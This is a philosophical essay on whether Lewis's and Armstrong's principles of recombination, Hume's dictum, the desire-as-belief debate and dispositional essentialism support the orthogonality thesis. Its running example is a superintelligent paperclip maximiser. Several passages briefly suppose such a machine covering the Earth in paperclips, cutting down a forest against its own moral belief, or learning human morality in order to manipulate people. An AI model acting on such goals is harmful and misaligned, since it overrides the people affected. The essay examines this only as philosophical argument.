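The two theories can give different results. If we recombine whole objects and their spatial parts, Lewis says, we can put the head and neck of an emu on the body of a kangaroo, but we can't give a particle the mass of an electron and the charge of a quark. A particle's mass is not one of its spatial parts. If we recombine universals, as Armstrong does, we can separate the mass from the charge and get a new kind of particle.

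This extra freedom is a problem because many properties seem to exclude each other. For example, nothing can be both a hydrogen atom and a helium atom. Armstrong can answer that these are structural universals built from shared simpler ones, so they are not wholly distinct. But if positive and negative charge are as simple as physics suggests, his theory implies that a single particle could have had both at once. Lewis suggests that only the laws of nature prevent this, and that the laws could have been different. He prefers this to concluding from philosophy alone that charge must have a hidden structure physicists have missed.

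Relations raise the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Possible Worlds*, unrestricted recombination means that if a simple relation can hold from one simple object to another, it can hold in both directions in the same world. No simple relation could then be one-way by necessity, as "earlier than" seems to be.

The orthogonality thesis looks more like the case of the electron and the quark than that of the emu and the kangaroo. A mind's intelligence and its goals are features of one thing and don't obviously correspond to separate parts of it. Lewis's principle for individuals therefore doesn't straightforwardly apply to them, and Armstrong's version applies only if intelligence and goals are, or consist of, the right kind of universals.

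### What recombination does not settle

Lewis held that recombining what actually exists doesn't give us every possibility. There might have been fundamental properties that nothing in our world has, which he called alien properties, and recombining familiar properties doesn't produce them. A familiar quantity could also have had a value that never in fact occurs, like a missing shade of blue. So failure to obtain something by recombination doesn't show that it is impossible. Armstrong disagreed about alien properties, since he held that recombining actual universals gives every possibility.

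To use the principle, we also need ingredients that we already accept as possible. We can't show that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible by assuming that some world contains one to copy. The uncontroversial ingredients are presumably a highly intelligent machine and a simpler device that pursues paperclips. Coexistence then gives us a world that contains both. Critics of orthogonality can accept this, because the thesis is about a single agent with both features.

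Schwarz illustrates the general point with shapes and colours. If no red thing happens to be a dodecagon, a principle about copying whole things doesn't imply that one could have been. That would require a principle about distributing properties, which would have to be restricted, since nothing can be both red and not red, and a solitary object can't be an uncle. Schwarz suggests limiting it to intrinsic, non-redundant properties, such as those Lewis regards as fundamental. It is far from obvious whether being highly intelligent or wanting paperclips is such a property.

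Another limit is that duplicates are only guaranteed to share intrinsic properties. A perfect duplicate of a ten-pound note, in a world with no banks and no people, would have the same ink and paper but wouldn't be money. Bricker points out that even a duplicate of an electron need not be an electron, if being one depends partly on something outside the particle, such as the laws that govern it. Likewise, any property of a mind that depends on its surroundings or history might not carry over to a duplicate.

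The principle also doesn't determine how we should describe what we have assembled. It implies that there is a world where an emu's head, blinking and turning, sits on the body of a hopping kangaroo, but it leaves open whether the head steers the body and whether the result counts as one animal. We would have to work that out from what steering is and what makes something an animal.

A possible world built by recombination may have very different laws from ours. A talking head with no lungs to supply it with air, for example, is metaphysically possible, but few people would expect to encounter one. Even a successful appeal to recombination would therefore leave open whether the actual laws of nature allow a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

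### The Forrest–Armstrong argument

Could anything at all coexist with anything else if we dropped the proviso about size and shape? In 1984 Peter Forrest and David Armstrong argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction. Bricker reconstructs the argument in fourteen steps, of which these are the main ones:

1. Suppose that for any possible things whatever, some world contains non-overlapping duplicates of all of them.
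2. Worlds are themselves possible things, so some enormous world contains non-overlapping duplicates of all the worlds. Following Nolan, Bricker calls it Giganto.
3. Let *k* be the number of atoms in Giganto, where an atom is a thing with no smaller parts. There are 2^*k* − 1 ways to select one or more of them.
4. For each selection, there is a world with just those atoms and none of the others.
5. Giganto contains duplicates of all these worlds, none overlapping another, and each has at least one atom. So Giganto has at least 2^*k* − 1 atoms.
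6. But 2^*k* − 1 is greater than *k* whenever *k* is greater than 1.

If Giganto had three atoms, for instance, it would have to contain seven separate worlds and therefore at least seven atoms. The same problem arises if Giganto has infinitely many atoms, because Georg Cantor proved that 2^*k* is greater than *k* for infinite numbers as well.

Forrest and Armstrong meant this as an objection to Lewis's theory of worlds. Lewis thought the argument was sound but refuted only the unqualified principle in the first step. He had never accepted that principle and saw no strong reason to. With the proviso, things can coexist only if some possible spacetime has room for them, and none has room for duplicates of all the worlds.

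Nolan, in *Recombination unbound* (1996), replies that Lewis conceded too quickly, because different selections of atoms need not produce different worlds. Suppose that Giganto's three atoms are duplicates and all the same distance apart. Keeping the first and second gives the same kind of world as keeping the second and third, so the selections produce only three kinds of world, with one, two or three atoms. Nolan recommends accepting unrestricted recombination and concluding that there are too many worlds to form a set.

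Bricker agrees that this step has a gap but thinks we can fill it. It is implausible that all possible atoms are exactly alike, or that all worlds with the same number of atoms have the same structure, and once we allow more variety, the contradiction returns. He therefore sides with Lewis against the unrestricted principle. But he warns that the proviso will achieve nothing if spacetimes can be any size, since there would then always be room. Lewis needs a principled account of which spacetimes are possible, or the restriction will look like a device for avoiding the paradox.

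The Giganto argument doesn't directly bear on whether a machine could have the goal of making paperclips, but it is a useful example of how a combination can be impossible even though each ingredient is possible. Each world raises no problem on its own, and we discover the conflict only by working out what a whole containing all of them would be like.

### Why believe Hume's dictum?

The philosopher Jessica Wilson asks why anyone should accept Hume's dictum, which she states as the claim that there are no metaphysically necessary connections between distinct, intrinsically typed entities. Entities are intrinsically typed when we pick them out by their intrinsic properties, so the fact that uncles require nieces or nephews is no counterexample. She complains that philosophers who use the dictum today reject Hume's own arguments for it and don't supply any of their own. Hume relied on his theory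 that all our ideas are copies of earlier impressions or are built from such copies, and few of his modern followers want to defend that theory.

Jessica Wilson argues against the view that the dictum is analytic, or true because of what its words mean, though she finds the suggestion initially somewhat plausible. We could make the dictum analytic by defining distinct things as those that can exist apart. But we would then have to know whether two things can exist apart before we could call them distinct, so the dictum couldn't help us find out.

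Another reason to accept the principle is that it is intuitive. It would be very odd if the existence of a dragon ruled out unicorns, and we don't seem to need an argument to see this. Jessica Wilson again grants the initial case but denies that it survives scrutiny. The intuition is certainly less secure for things other than dragons and heads. *Hume's Principle for Humeans* (2012) raises the problem of sets, which Humeans generally believe in. The set whose only member is Socrates apparently can't exist unless Socrates does, yet it isn't obvious that he is a part of it. Philosophers who think that properties have their causal powers essentially also don't share the intuition about causes and effects.

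She allows that the dictum might have indirect support, and theoretical economy is one possible source. Guigon, in *Structural Parsimony*, proposes replacing the dictum with a rule of method: "do not necessarily connect distinct entities beyond necessity". David Armstrong held a similar view. He admitted that the independence of the elements is ultimately an empirical matter, but thought we are entitled to assume it, for simplicity, until something refutes it.

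This seems the most sensible defence, though it supports less than the dictum itself. The rule gives us a reason not to posit a conflict between intelligence and a goal without grounds, but it doesn't justify ignoring a critic's evidence of one.

Lewis argued that we should believe in his worlds because they help to explain many things, including causation, properties and the content of thought. Recombination is part of the theory he defended in this way. Menzies objects that a single world could contain several universes with no connection in space or time, whereas Lewis's definitions would count each of them as a separate world. Jessica Wilson argues that recombination also fails to generate some possibilities, such as distinct fundamental things in the same place, though Lewis's defenders reply that his theory can include them.

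Alastair Wilson offers a reason to accept plenitude that doesn't depend on believing in Lewis's worlds. He interprets the demand for it as an application of the standards by which we judge any theory. A theory of possibility that allowed dragons and unicorns separately but not together would be worse for containing an arbitrary gap. This gives us a reason to reject unexplained exclusions, but not ones that somebody can explain.

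## Are goals and cognitive capacities distinct enough to recombine?

Recombination applies only to distinct things, so a defender of orthogonality who relies on it must show that a mind's goals are distinct from whatever makes it intelligent. Hume's philosophy seems to offer a way to do this, because he denied necessary connections within the mind as well as outside it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, attribute to him the view that no belief rationally requires a desire and no desire rationally requires a belief, even in a perfectly rational agent. Together with the principle of recombination, this suggests the following argument:

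1. Beliefs and desires are distinct existences.
2. Any distinct existences can occur together or apart.
3. So any belief, or any other cognitive state, can go with any desire.
4. An agent's intelligence depends on its cognitive states, and its final goals are desires.
5. So any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

Someone who accepts recombination in general can still question whether beliefs and desires are distinct in the sense that recombination requires. They can also question whether a conclusion about intelligence follows from a claim about beliefs.

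### Smith's argument that beliefs and desires come apart

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II* (first published in 1996), takes "reason" here to mean the faculty that regulates belief, and "passion" to cover every desire, including calm ones. On this reading, our desires set our aims and our beliefs only guide us in achieving them. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, explains that beliefs and desires are distinct existences if one can exist without the other. He finds it fairly intuitive that they are distinct, since two people with exactly the same beliefs may act very differently if they want different things. For example, two diners may agree about every dish on the menu and order different meals.

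The philosopher Michael Smith offers a more systematic argument, first in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and then in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He distinguishes beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". Roughly, a belief has to fit the world, whereas the world has to fit a desire. Sobel and Copp, who criticise the idea, explain that Smith understands this in terms of how beliefs and desires respond when a person perceives that something is not so. Suppose you look at the kettle and see that it is off. If you believed it was on, that belief will tend to disappear. If you wanted it to be on, that desire will tend to survive, and you will probably switch the kettle on.

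If Smith is right, no state can be both a belief that the kettle is on and a desire that it be on, because perceiving that the kettle is off would tend both to remove the state and to leave it in place. He also holds that it is always possible to have a belief-like state without the desire-like state, and vice versa. The kettle example shows at most that there are two states, and to infer that either could exist alone we need Hume's dictum or something like it. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply published in *Mind* in the same year as Smith's paper, objected that he had neither identified the central issue nor settled it in Hume's favour.

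Even if beliefs and desires can vary independently, good reasoning might still change what an agent wants. Smith himself thought so. As Sinhababu describes the account in *The Moral Problem*, an evaluative belief is a belief about what one would want if one were fully rational, and a rational person who forms such a belief tends to acquire the matching desire. Someone could have the belief without the desire, but they would not be fully rational. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) writes that the book gave the wrong explanation of what makes intrinsic desires open to reasoned criticism. But the general position remains available, and a defender of orthogonality has to answer it by arguing that an agent can be irrational in this way and still be excellent at prediction and planning.

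### Besires

Some opponents of Hume respond that a single state can function as both a belief and a desire. J. E. J. Altham called such a state a "besire". According to *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, a besire that *p* is one mental state comprising a belief that *p* and a desire to act as if that belief is true. On this theory, a woman who judges that she ought to help a stranger doesn't need a further desire to motivate her, because the judgement is already a motive.

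Smith's test doesn't obviously rule this out, because no single perception has to both remove the woman's judgement and preserve it. Her judgement is like a belief that helping would be right and like a desire to help. It will tend to disappear if she finds out that the stranger doesn't need help, but if she notices only that she hasn't helped yet, it will tend to remain and she will act.

A better objection is that motivation can fade while the belief stays. A doctor who becomes severely depressed may still believe that she ought to help her patients but no longer want to. *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* uses cases of this general kind, in which a new bodily condition ends the desire but not the belief, to argue that the two were distinct states all along. It also claims that this argument succeeds where Smith's fails.

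A defender of besires can reply that an ordinary belief has replaced the original state. Cutting the prongs off a spork leaves a sort of spoon, but that doesn't mean the spork was a spoon with a separate fork attached. The reply seems coherent to the extent that the doctor's case is compatible with her having started with either one state or two.

This matters less for orthogonality than it might seem, because on either account the doctor ends up believing that she ought to help but not wanting to. An opponent might insist that she no longer fully grasps her patients' need, and that anyone who did would be moved by it. But he would then have to show that an agent needs this kind of grasp to predict and plan well. Otherwise a superintelligence could have ordinary beliefs where a good person has besires, or could make no moral judgements at all.

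### Roles and the states that play them

Lewis's principle of recombination applies to things that do not overlap, and the copies match the originals in their intrinsic properties. It is doubtful that beliefs and desires qualify, even on Lewis's own theory of mind. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis defends a version of functionalism on which mental states are contingently identical to physical states, in particular neural ones. On his view, a neural state is the belief that it is raining because of its causal role, which consists of what typically causes it and what it typically causes in combination with other states.

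Part of a belief's role is to combine with desires to produce action. The belief that it is raining will make you take an umbrella if you want to stay dry, but not if you want to get wet. The role of a desire involves beliefs in the same way, so common-sense psychology defines the two together. In Lewis's theory of interpretation, which Adrian Piper discusses in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, we also attribute them together, by looking for a combination that makes sense of what the person does.

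Like the fact that an uncle must have a niece or nephew, this is not a counterexample to Hume's dictum, because a role is not an intrinsic property. But before we apply recombination to beliefs and desires, we have to ask whether we are copying the roles or the neural states that play them.

Suppose that a state of your brain, *B*, plays the role of a belief about rain, and a state of someone else's brain, *D*, plays the role of a desire for tea. If *B* and *D* are distinct, recombination gives us a world containing a duplicate of each. But a duplicate need not play the same role as the original, just as a duplicate banknote need not be money. The duplicate of *B* might not respond to rain, and might not combine with any desire to produce an action. It would then be the same kind of neural state as your belief without being a belief.

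We might also want to combine two states within one brain that turn out to share neurons. Those states would overlap, so Lewis's principle wouldn't tell us that either could exist without the other. Whether they overlap depends on how the brain works, and we can't learn that from the meanings of "belief" and "desire".

### Two machines

Two imaginary machines in a stationery factory illustrate the difference. One is a planner built from separate parts. Its predictor estimates what each plan will produce, its utility function scores each predicted result, and its search procedure picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose it predicts that plan A will produce 10 paperclips and 2 staples, and plan B 4 paperclips and 20 staples. If the utility function counts paperclips, the machine chooses A. If we replace that function with one that counts staples, the machine chooses B, although its predictions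 are the same and just as accurate.

Even here, the new part has to fit the others. Suppose we install a utility function that scores plans by how happy the factory's workers will be. The predictor doesn't estimate anyone's happiness, so the function can't score the plans. The machine has all the parts, but it doesn't have the goal of making workers happy.

The other machine is a tiny neural network with two weights, *a* and *b*, which are adjustable numbers that determine its output. Given an order for *p* paperclips and *s* staples, it calculates

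*ap* + *bs*

and uses the answer for two purposes. It reports the answer as its forecast of how many seconds the order will take, and when there are several orders, it accepts the one with the highest answer. Suppose that a paperclip really takes three seconds to make and a staple takes one. The forecasts will always be right only if *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, and the network will then prefer an extra paperclip to an extra staple. It would prefer the staple only if *b* were greater than *a*.

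Suppose one network has weights 3 and 1 and forecasts accurately, and another has weights 2 and 5 and prefers staples. If we swap their second weights, we get two more networks.

| *a* | *b* | Always forecasts accurately? | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Paperclips |
| 2 | 5 | No | Staples |
| 3 | 5 | No | Staples |
| 2 | 1 | No | Paperclips |

We can build all four, but none combines the accuracy of the first with the preference of the second, and no other weights would either. Both traits belong to the whole network, so neither is located in a single weight that we could transplant.

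An engineer could solve the problem by adding a separate pair of weights for preferences, which would make the network more like the planner. The orthogonality thesis needs only one suitable design for each goal, so the network isn't a counterexample. But it does show that two traits may not recombine even if the parts of the systems that have them do. We know that accurate prediction and a preference for staples can go together in the planner because we know how the planner works, and Hume's dictum adds nothing to this. Whether a large trained network is more like the planner or this network is a separate question.

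### One belief, all beliefs and a level of intelligence

The argument from distinctness also moves between claims of different strengths:

- The single-belief claim: for any belief and any desire, some possible agent has the belief without the desire.
- The all-beliefs claim: some possible agent has all the beliefs of a given highly intelligent agent, without a given desire.
- The intelligence claim: some possible agent is highly intelligent without having a given final goal.

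The single-belief claim doesn't entail the all-beliefs claim. Suppose a desire *d* must arise in any mind that holds three beliefs, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, but need not arise in a mind that holds only one or two of them. Then ◇(*b*₁ ∧ ¬*d*), ◇(*b*₂ ∧ ¬*d*) and ◇(*b*₃ ∧ ¬*d*) are all true, but ◇(*b*₁ ∧ *b*₂ ∧ *b*₃ ∧ ¬*d*) is false. An anti-Humean might think something like this happens when a person believes that an animal is in agony, that its agony is as bad as her own would be, and that she could easily end it.

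A Humean can avoid this gap by applying the dictum to the whole set of beliefs at once, or by accepting the stronger view that Sinhababu finds in Hume, that no combination of beliefs is enough to create a desire through reasoning. But the all-beliefs claim has another difficulty, because agents have beliefs about themselves. A well-informed paperclip maximiser believes that it wants paperclips. If we change only its desire, so that it wants staples, it will be wrong about its own goal and mispredict its own behaviour. To keep it equally well informed, we also have to change some of its beliefs.

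That adjustment may be easy to make, but the step from beliefs to intelligence is harder. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is a skill, and a skill isn't a collection of beliefs. An agent might know everything in an encyclopaedia and still plan badly because it never thinks to ask which facts are relevant. If asking good questions depends on some desire, such as a wish to find things out, then the all-beliefs claim could be true while the intelligence claim was false. Arbital argues that a paperclip maximiser might want to find things out to make more paperclips. This is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the fact that beliefs and desires are distinct.

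The intelligence claim could also be true even if the other two were false. If a certain belief necessarily brought a desire with it, some highly intelligent agent might still lack that belief, because equally skilful agents can believe very different things.

All these claims are about what an agent could be without, so they don't rule out a necessary exclusion between intelligence and wanting paperclips.

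### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, tries to prove that beliefs about what is good do not necessarily bring matching desires. He imagines a university department choosing between two job candidates, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is your old friend and a pleasant colleague. Meane is the opposite, but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that this appointment would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean will say that your belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that you had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that Humeans never said that only warm desires could motivate anyone.

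The anti-Humean might answer that the cold desire just is the belief, or that it necessarily accompanies it. To test this, Lewis uses decision theory, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and degrees of desire as values. Let *A*° be the proposition that *A* is good. P(*A*°) is how strongly the agent believes this, and V(*A*) is how much the agent desires *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for any rational agent, and whatever that agent has learned,

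V(*A*) = P(*A*°)

In her chapter *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, Piper complains that Lewis doesn't name any philosopher who holds this view. She adds that people obviously violate it, for instance by believing that it would be good to trade in an old Volkswagen while wanting to keep it forever. But the view is about rational agents, so her example might not refute it if the car's owner is being irrational.

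Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the simpler proof that Lewis gave in 1996. It relies on the standard formula for how much an agent desires *A*:

V(*A*) = Σ P(*w* | *A*) *u*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for each possible world, P(*w* | *A*) is the probability of that world given *A*, and *u*(*w*) is how much the agent values it. V(*A*) is therefore an average over the ways in which *A* could be true. The proof then goes as follows:

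1. Suppose that the agent learns that *A* is true. V(*A*) already took *A* for granted, so it stays the same.
2. The agent's new degree of belief in *A*° is the old P(*A*° | *A*).
3. If the thesis is true both before and after this, then P(*A*°) and P(*A*° | *A*) both equal V(*A*), so they equal each other.
4. *A* and *A*° must therefore be independent, meaning that the truth of *A* makes no difference to the probability of *A*°. They must also remain independent whatever else the agent learns.
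5. But some information makes them dependent.

Suppose *A* and *A*° are independent and each have probability 0.5. The agent then learns that at least one of them is true.

| Possibility | Before | After learning "*A* or *A*°" |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *A*° | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| *A* but not *A*° | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| *A*° but not *A* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |

*A*° is true in two of the three remaining cases, so P(*A*°) is now 2/3. *A* is also true in two of them, but *A*° is true in only one of those, so P(*A*° | *A*) is 1/2 and the two propositions are no longer independent. The agent's desire also doesn't match its belief. V(*A*) depends only on the cases in which *A* is true, and the information hasn't changed their relative probabilities, so V(*A*) is still 1/2, although the agent now believes to degree 2/3 that *A* is good.

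In *Doing What Is Best*, Christian Piller explains why the independence condition is implausible anyway. It implies that nothing can be evidence of its own goodness. But suppose that John goes to a party only if he is in a good mood, and that his good mood would make the party a success. If he turns up, that is evidence that his turning up is a good thing.

### How anti-Humeans reply to Lewis

The philosopher Huw Price gives a similar example in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). He imagines that he is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha and cares only about money. He would consider her death good only if there were no recession, because a recession would destroy her fortune. She also hates the idea of dying in a recession and would try to stay alive through one. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a recession is 1/2, and that her probability of dying is 1/3 in a recession and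 2/3 otherwise. The probability that her death would be good is then 1/2. But her death would be evidence that there was no recession, so the probability that it is good, given that she dies, is 2/3.

Price thinks the anti-Humean should match desire to the second of these figures, so that V(*A*) = P(*A*° | *A*). His reason is that we should judge a possible outcome assuming it actually happens. This revised thesis holds in Lewis's worked case, since V(*A*) and P(*A*° | *A*) both stay at 1/2.

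Piller objects to Price's formula by pointing to people who believe that ours is the best possible world, and that it contains everything good and nothing else. If they are unsure whether *A* will happen, the formula implies that they desire both *A* and its opposite to the highest degree. Piller regards this as inconsistent, because *A* and its opposite can't both be among the good things that happen. The objection doesn't seem decisive, since someone who thinks that whatever happens is for the best might sensibly be ready to welcome either outcome.

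Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's result but argue that it depends on the order of the quantifiers. Lewis assumes that for each *A* there is one proposition, *A*°, that is the same for all agents at all times. They suggest that *A*° might vary with an agent's beliefs and desires. For instance, on a view G. E. Moore discussed, "it is good that *A*" means "I approve of *A*". If new information changes what I approve of, it may also change which proposition *A*° is, and then Lewis's proof no longer works.

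Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because we can almost always find some proposition that the agent believes to the right degree without having any reason to say it is the proposition that *A* is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory". They also describe less trivial versions of the reply, including a theory on which the right action is the one that produces the most good by the agent's own estimate.

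These versions have different implications for orthogonality. If "good" only means "I approve of it", a paperclip maximiser can satisfy the desire-as-belief thesis, because it approves of paperclips and knows that it does. But if goodness is the same for everyone and only estimates of it vary between agents, any agent that formed beliefs about what was good, and whose desires had to match those beliefs, would be drawn towards the same good.

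Other critics doubt Lewis's proof or the thesis it attacks. Williams points out that even if learning works as Lewis assumes, a rational agent might not be able to learn "*A* or *A*°" without learning anything else. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argues that both sides should match desires to *expected* goodness, which is an average and not a degree of belief in any one proposition. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) strengthen Lewis's result but suggest that anti-Humeans can escape it by adopting causal decision theory, which assesses an act by what it would bring about. Williams replies that, given certain assumptions, versions of the argument also arise in causal decision theory. In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) argues that the proof fails by Lewis's own principles. Given this disagreement, it would be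 unwise to rest orthogonality on the proof.

Even if Lewis's proof is sound, it leaves room for some necessary links between belief and desire. The agent in the worked case was unsure whether *A* was good. Someone who is certain that *A* is good will also be certain of it given *A*, so the mismatch doesn't arise. The proof is therefore compatible with the claim that anyone who is certain that preventing torture is good must want to some extent to prevent it. That might be enough for an optimist about superintelligence, provided that a superintelligence would become certain of such things and that the resulting desire would be strong enough.

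### If Hume was wrong about motivation

Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, orthogonality could still hold in the three ways Bostrom suggests, but each depends on a further assumption.

A superintelligence with an overriding standing desire might believe that it ought to spare a forest, and be somewhat moved to spare it, but want paperclips a thousand times more. It would cut the forest down even though, unlike the original paperclip maximiser, it has a second final goal. The suggestion works only if high intelligence does not limit how strong the standing desire can be relative to the moral one.

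A superintelligence that lacked the motivating beliefs could still understand human morality. To manipulate people, it would have to know a great deal about what they consider right and wrong, but it could know this without having moral opinions, as an atheist can know exactly which foods a religion forbids. If there are objective moral facts, even a superintelligence might miss them, because it might never investigate them if it expected the answers to be useless for making paperclips.

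Bostrom proposes the more neutral term "optimization process" for a system too alien to have clear counterparts of beliefs and desires. A theory of how beliefs motivate people would not obviously apply to such a system. But, as he says, this would defend the orthogonality thesis only if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. That condition is so close to the thesis that anyone who doubts the thesis will have the same reason to doubt that we could meet the condition.

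## Dispositional essentialism and the limits of free recombination

Even if a mind's goals are wholly distinct from its intelligence, dispositional essentialists would deny that Hume's dictum lets us recombine them, because they think the dictum is false. They hold that at least some fundamental properties have their causal powers essentially. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and the behaviour is its manifestation. Sugar, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water even when it is dry.

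Electric charge is the usual example of a property with essential powers. Two electrons repel each other. On the Humean picture that Ellis and Lierse (1994) criticise in *Dispositional essentialism*, a thing's properties don't settle how it behaves, because that also depends on the laws of nature, which could have been different. So in some possible world electrons have exactly the charge they have here but attract each other. Ellis and Lierse reply that a particle is an electron only if it behaves as electrons do, so electrons must repel each other in every world that contains them.

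If they are right, Hume's dictum fails for charge. Suppose two electrons are at rest a millimetre apart, with nothing else nearby, and a moment later they are further apart. These events are distinct, since neither is part of the other, so recombination should give us a world in which two such electrons start the same way and then stay where they are. But if charge by its nature repels like charge, there is no such world. Schwarz notes that this straightforwardly breaks Lewis's principle only if charge is intrinsic, because Lewis's duplicates need only share their intrinsic properties. Most philosophers who believe in powers would say that charge is intrinsic. Giannotti, in *Is There a Metaphysically Robust Distinction Between Natural and Artificial Dispositions?*, describes the view that all or many powers are intrinsic as close to orthodoxy.

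### Charge without repulsion

Someone who thinks that charge could exist without repulsion has to say what would make it charge. One answer is quidditism, the view that a property's identity doesn't depend on what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Transworld Identity* describes two worlds that match in all their causal facts and differ only in which property has which causal role. In the second world, for instance, mass might do everything that charge does here, and vice versa, and nobody living there could detect the difference. Lewis defended a version of this view, but Lenart (2020) argues in *On the Lewisian Principle of Recombination and Quidditism* that it doesn't fit Lewis's principle of recombination without important changes.

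In *Quidditism vs causal essentialism*, Sider quotes Chris Swoyer's complaint that if laws are contingent relations between properties, neutrons might have had a positive charge. A Humean can accept this consequence, though it may sound absurd, so the essentialist needs a further argument.

Ellis and Lierse point out that physics describes nearly all its most fundamental properties as powers, capacities or propensities. They argue that we must therefore either suppose that physicists will eventually find properties of another kind underneath or accept that some dispositions are basic. This argument has some force, but a quidditist can reply that experiments detect only what properties do, so physics would look much the same whether or not any dispositions were basic.

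In *Causal and Metaphysical Necessity*, Sydney Shoemaker (1998) argues that charge couldn't obey different laws in another possible world. He starts from how we think a thing could have been different. He could have been a plumber, because someone exactly like him at an earlier age could have gone on to become one, but he couldn't have been a poached egg, because nothing could start as a human being and survive as an egg. In general, he thinks, the ways a thing could vary from world to world match the ways it could vary within one world. Within our world, charge can be more common in one place than another, but it can't obey different laws on Mars or next week.

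A Humean will probably reject the step from one possible world to many. We call something a law only if it holds everywhere and always, so charge may obey the same laws on Mars more because of what we mean by "law" than because of the nature of charge.

### Necessary laws

If properties have their powers essentially, at least some laws of nature are metaphysically necessary. For example, like charges would repel in every world that contains charge. Bird (2004), in *Strong necessitarianism*, distinguishes two versions of this view. On the weaker version, worlds can still have different laws, for example by containing different fundamental properties. On the stronger version, all possible properties exist in all worlds, so the laws are the same everywhere. Bird sees no particularly strong reason to prefer the weaker version.

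Metaphysical and nomological possibility coincide on the stronger version and nearly coincide on the weaker one. A world without charge might contain some alien property with laws of its own. As Lange (2004) explains, essentialists regard our law about charge as true in that world, but only trivially, because nothing there has charge. We therefore can't learn from such a world what charged particles could do.

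The match may also be less exact for another reason. *A note on science and essentialism* raises the possibility that the fundamental constants could have had different values. Water might then have boiled at a temperature other than 100 °C and still have been water, so the law about its boiling point would not be necessary. An essentialist who holds that all the laws are necessary has to show that the constants also follow from the natures of things.

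If the laws of nature are necessary, the case for orthogonality loses a large class of examples. If the speed of light limits signals in every possible world, the mind spread across a galaxy that consults all its parts within a second is impossible, however clearly someone describes it. So is an agent with infinite computing power, if the laws rule out such a computer. A defender could still say that a mind made of alien ingredients might do these things, but that would be poor evidence about minds made of anything found in the actual world. *The Power of Powers*, which defends an account of this kind, concedes that it leaves the domain of the possible "radically diminished".

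A related view, which Giannini discusses in *New Powers for Dispositionalism*, ties possibility even more closely to actual things. It holds that the dispositions of actual entities make claims about possibility true, and that other possible worlds play no part. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would then be possible only if something that exists has the power to bring one about, perhaps through many intermediate steps. Engineers and computers might have such a power, but avoiding a gap in logical space would be no reason to think they do.

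Shoemaker argues that imagining different laws of nature doesn't show that they are possible. Hume thought we could imagine bread failing to nourish us. Shoemaker replies that we can picture people swallowing huge amounts of something that passes for strychnine and feeling fine, but it doesn't follow that human beings could survive that much strychnine. He grants that the scene is possible, since a stage magician or a film studio could produce it. Similarly, a film could show a machine giving brilliant answers while its factories cover the Earth in paperclips, but this wouldn't show that the machine could have both the intelligence and the final goal that the script gives it.

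### Intelligence and goals as dispositions

Minds seem to have dispositions too. *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* treats an animal that has learned to respond differently to different stimuli as having acquired a disposition, and finds the same approach appropriate for everyday mental states. This suggests an argument against orthogonality:

1. High intelligence is a disposition to predict accurately and to find effective plans in many kinds of situation.
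2. Having a final goal is a disposition to choose whatever one expects to achieve it.
3. Dispositions have their characteristic manifestations essentially.
4. Properties with essential manifestations can have necessary connections with one another, or can exclude one another.
5. So we can't assume, on the strength of Hume's dictum, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

The conclusion is only that we need some other reason to believe the thesis. That is a fair demand, but critics of orthogonality usually want to show that some goals really are closed to highly intelligent agents. Let *L* be the laws of nature, let *Ix* mean that *x* is highly intelligent, and let *Gx* mean that *x* has the final goal *G*. With □ for "it is necessary that", the stronger argument would be:

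□*L*

□(*L* → ¬∃*x*(*Ix* ∧ *Gx*))

Therefore □¬∃*x*(*Ix* ∧ *Gx*)

Dispositional essentialism supports the claim that the laws are necessary. For anything to follow about *G*, the laws would also have to prevent a highly intelligent agent from having *G*, and dispositional essentialism gives no reason to think they do.

Water is a case where we do know of an incompatibility. It can't stay liquid at 200 °C in an open pan, though neither "water" nor "200 °C" obviously rules out the other. We know this from experiments, and physics can explain it by the weakness of the bonds between the molecules. If the relevant laws and constants are necessary, liquid water in those conditions is impossible in every world, not just ours. But somebody had to discover the incompatibility before essentialism could make it necessary, and nobody has discovered one between high intelligence and the goal of making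 paperclips.

Essential powers also don't usually exclude each other. A muon, a short-lived relative of the electron, has the same charge but about two hundred times the mass, so the nature of charge evidently doesn't fix the amount of mass. One object can even have dispositions with opposite effects. A steel paperclip under a magnet has a tendency to rise and a tendency to fall, and it may hang still if the two balance.

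### From particles to planners

The claim that dispositions have their manifestations essentially can also mean two things. The first is that it is necessary that anything fragile tends to break when struck. Humeans accept this, because that is what "fragile" means. They deny only the second, which is that the structure underneath, such as the arrangement of molecules in a glass, would make the glass fragile in every possible world. Likewise, it is necessary that a highly intelligent agent plans well, but this follows from Bostrom's definition of intelligence and doesn't require any theory about charge.

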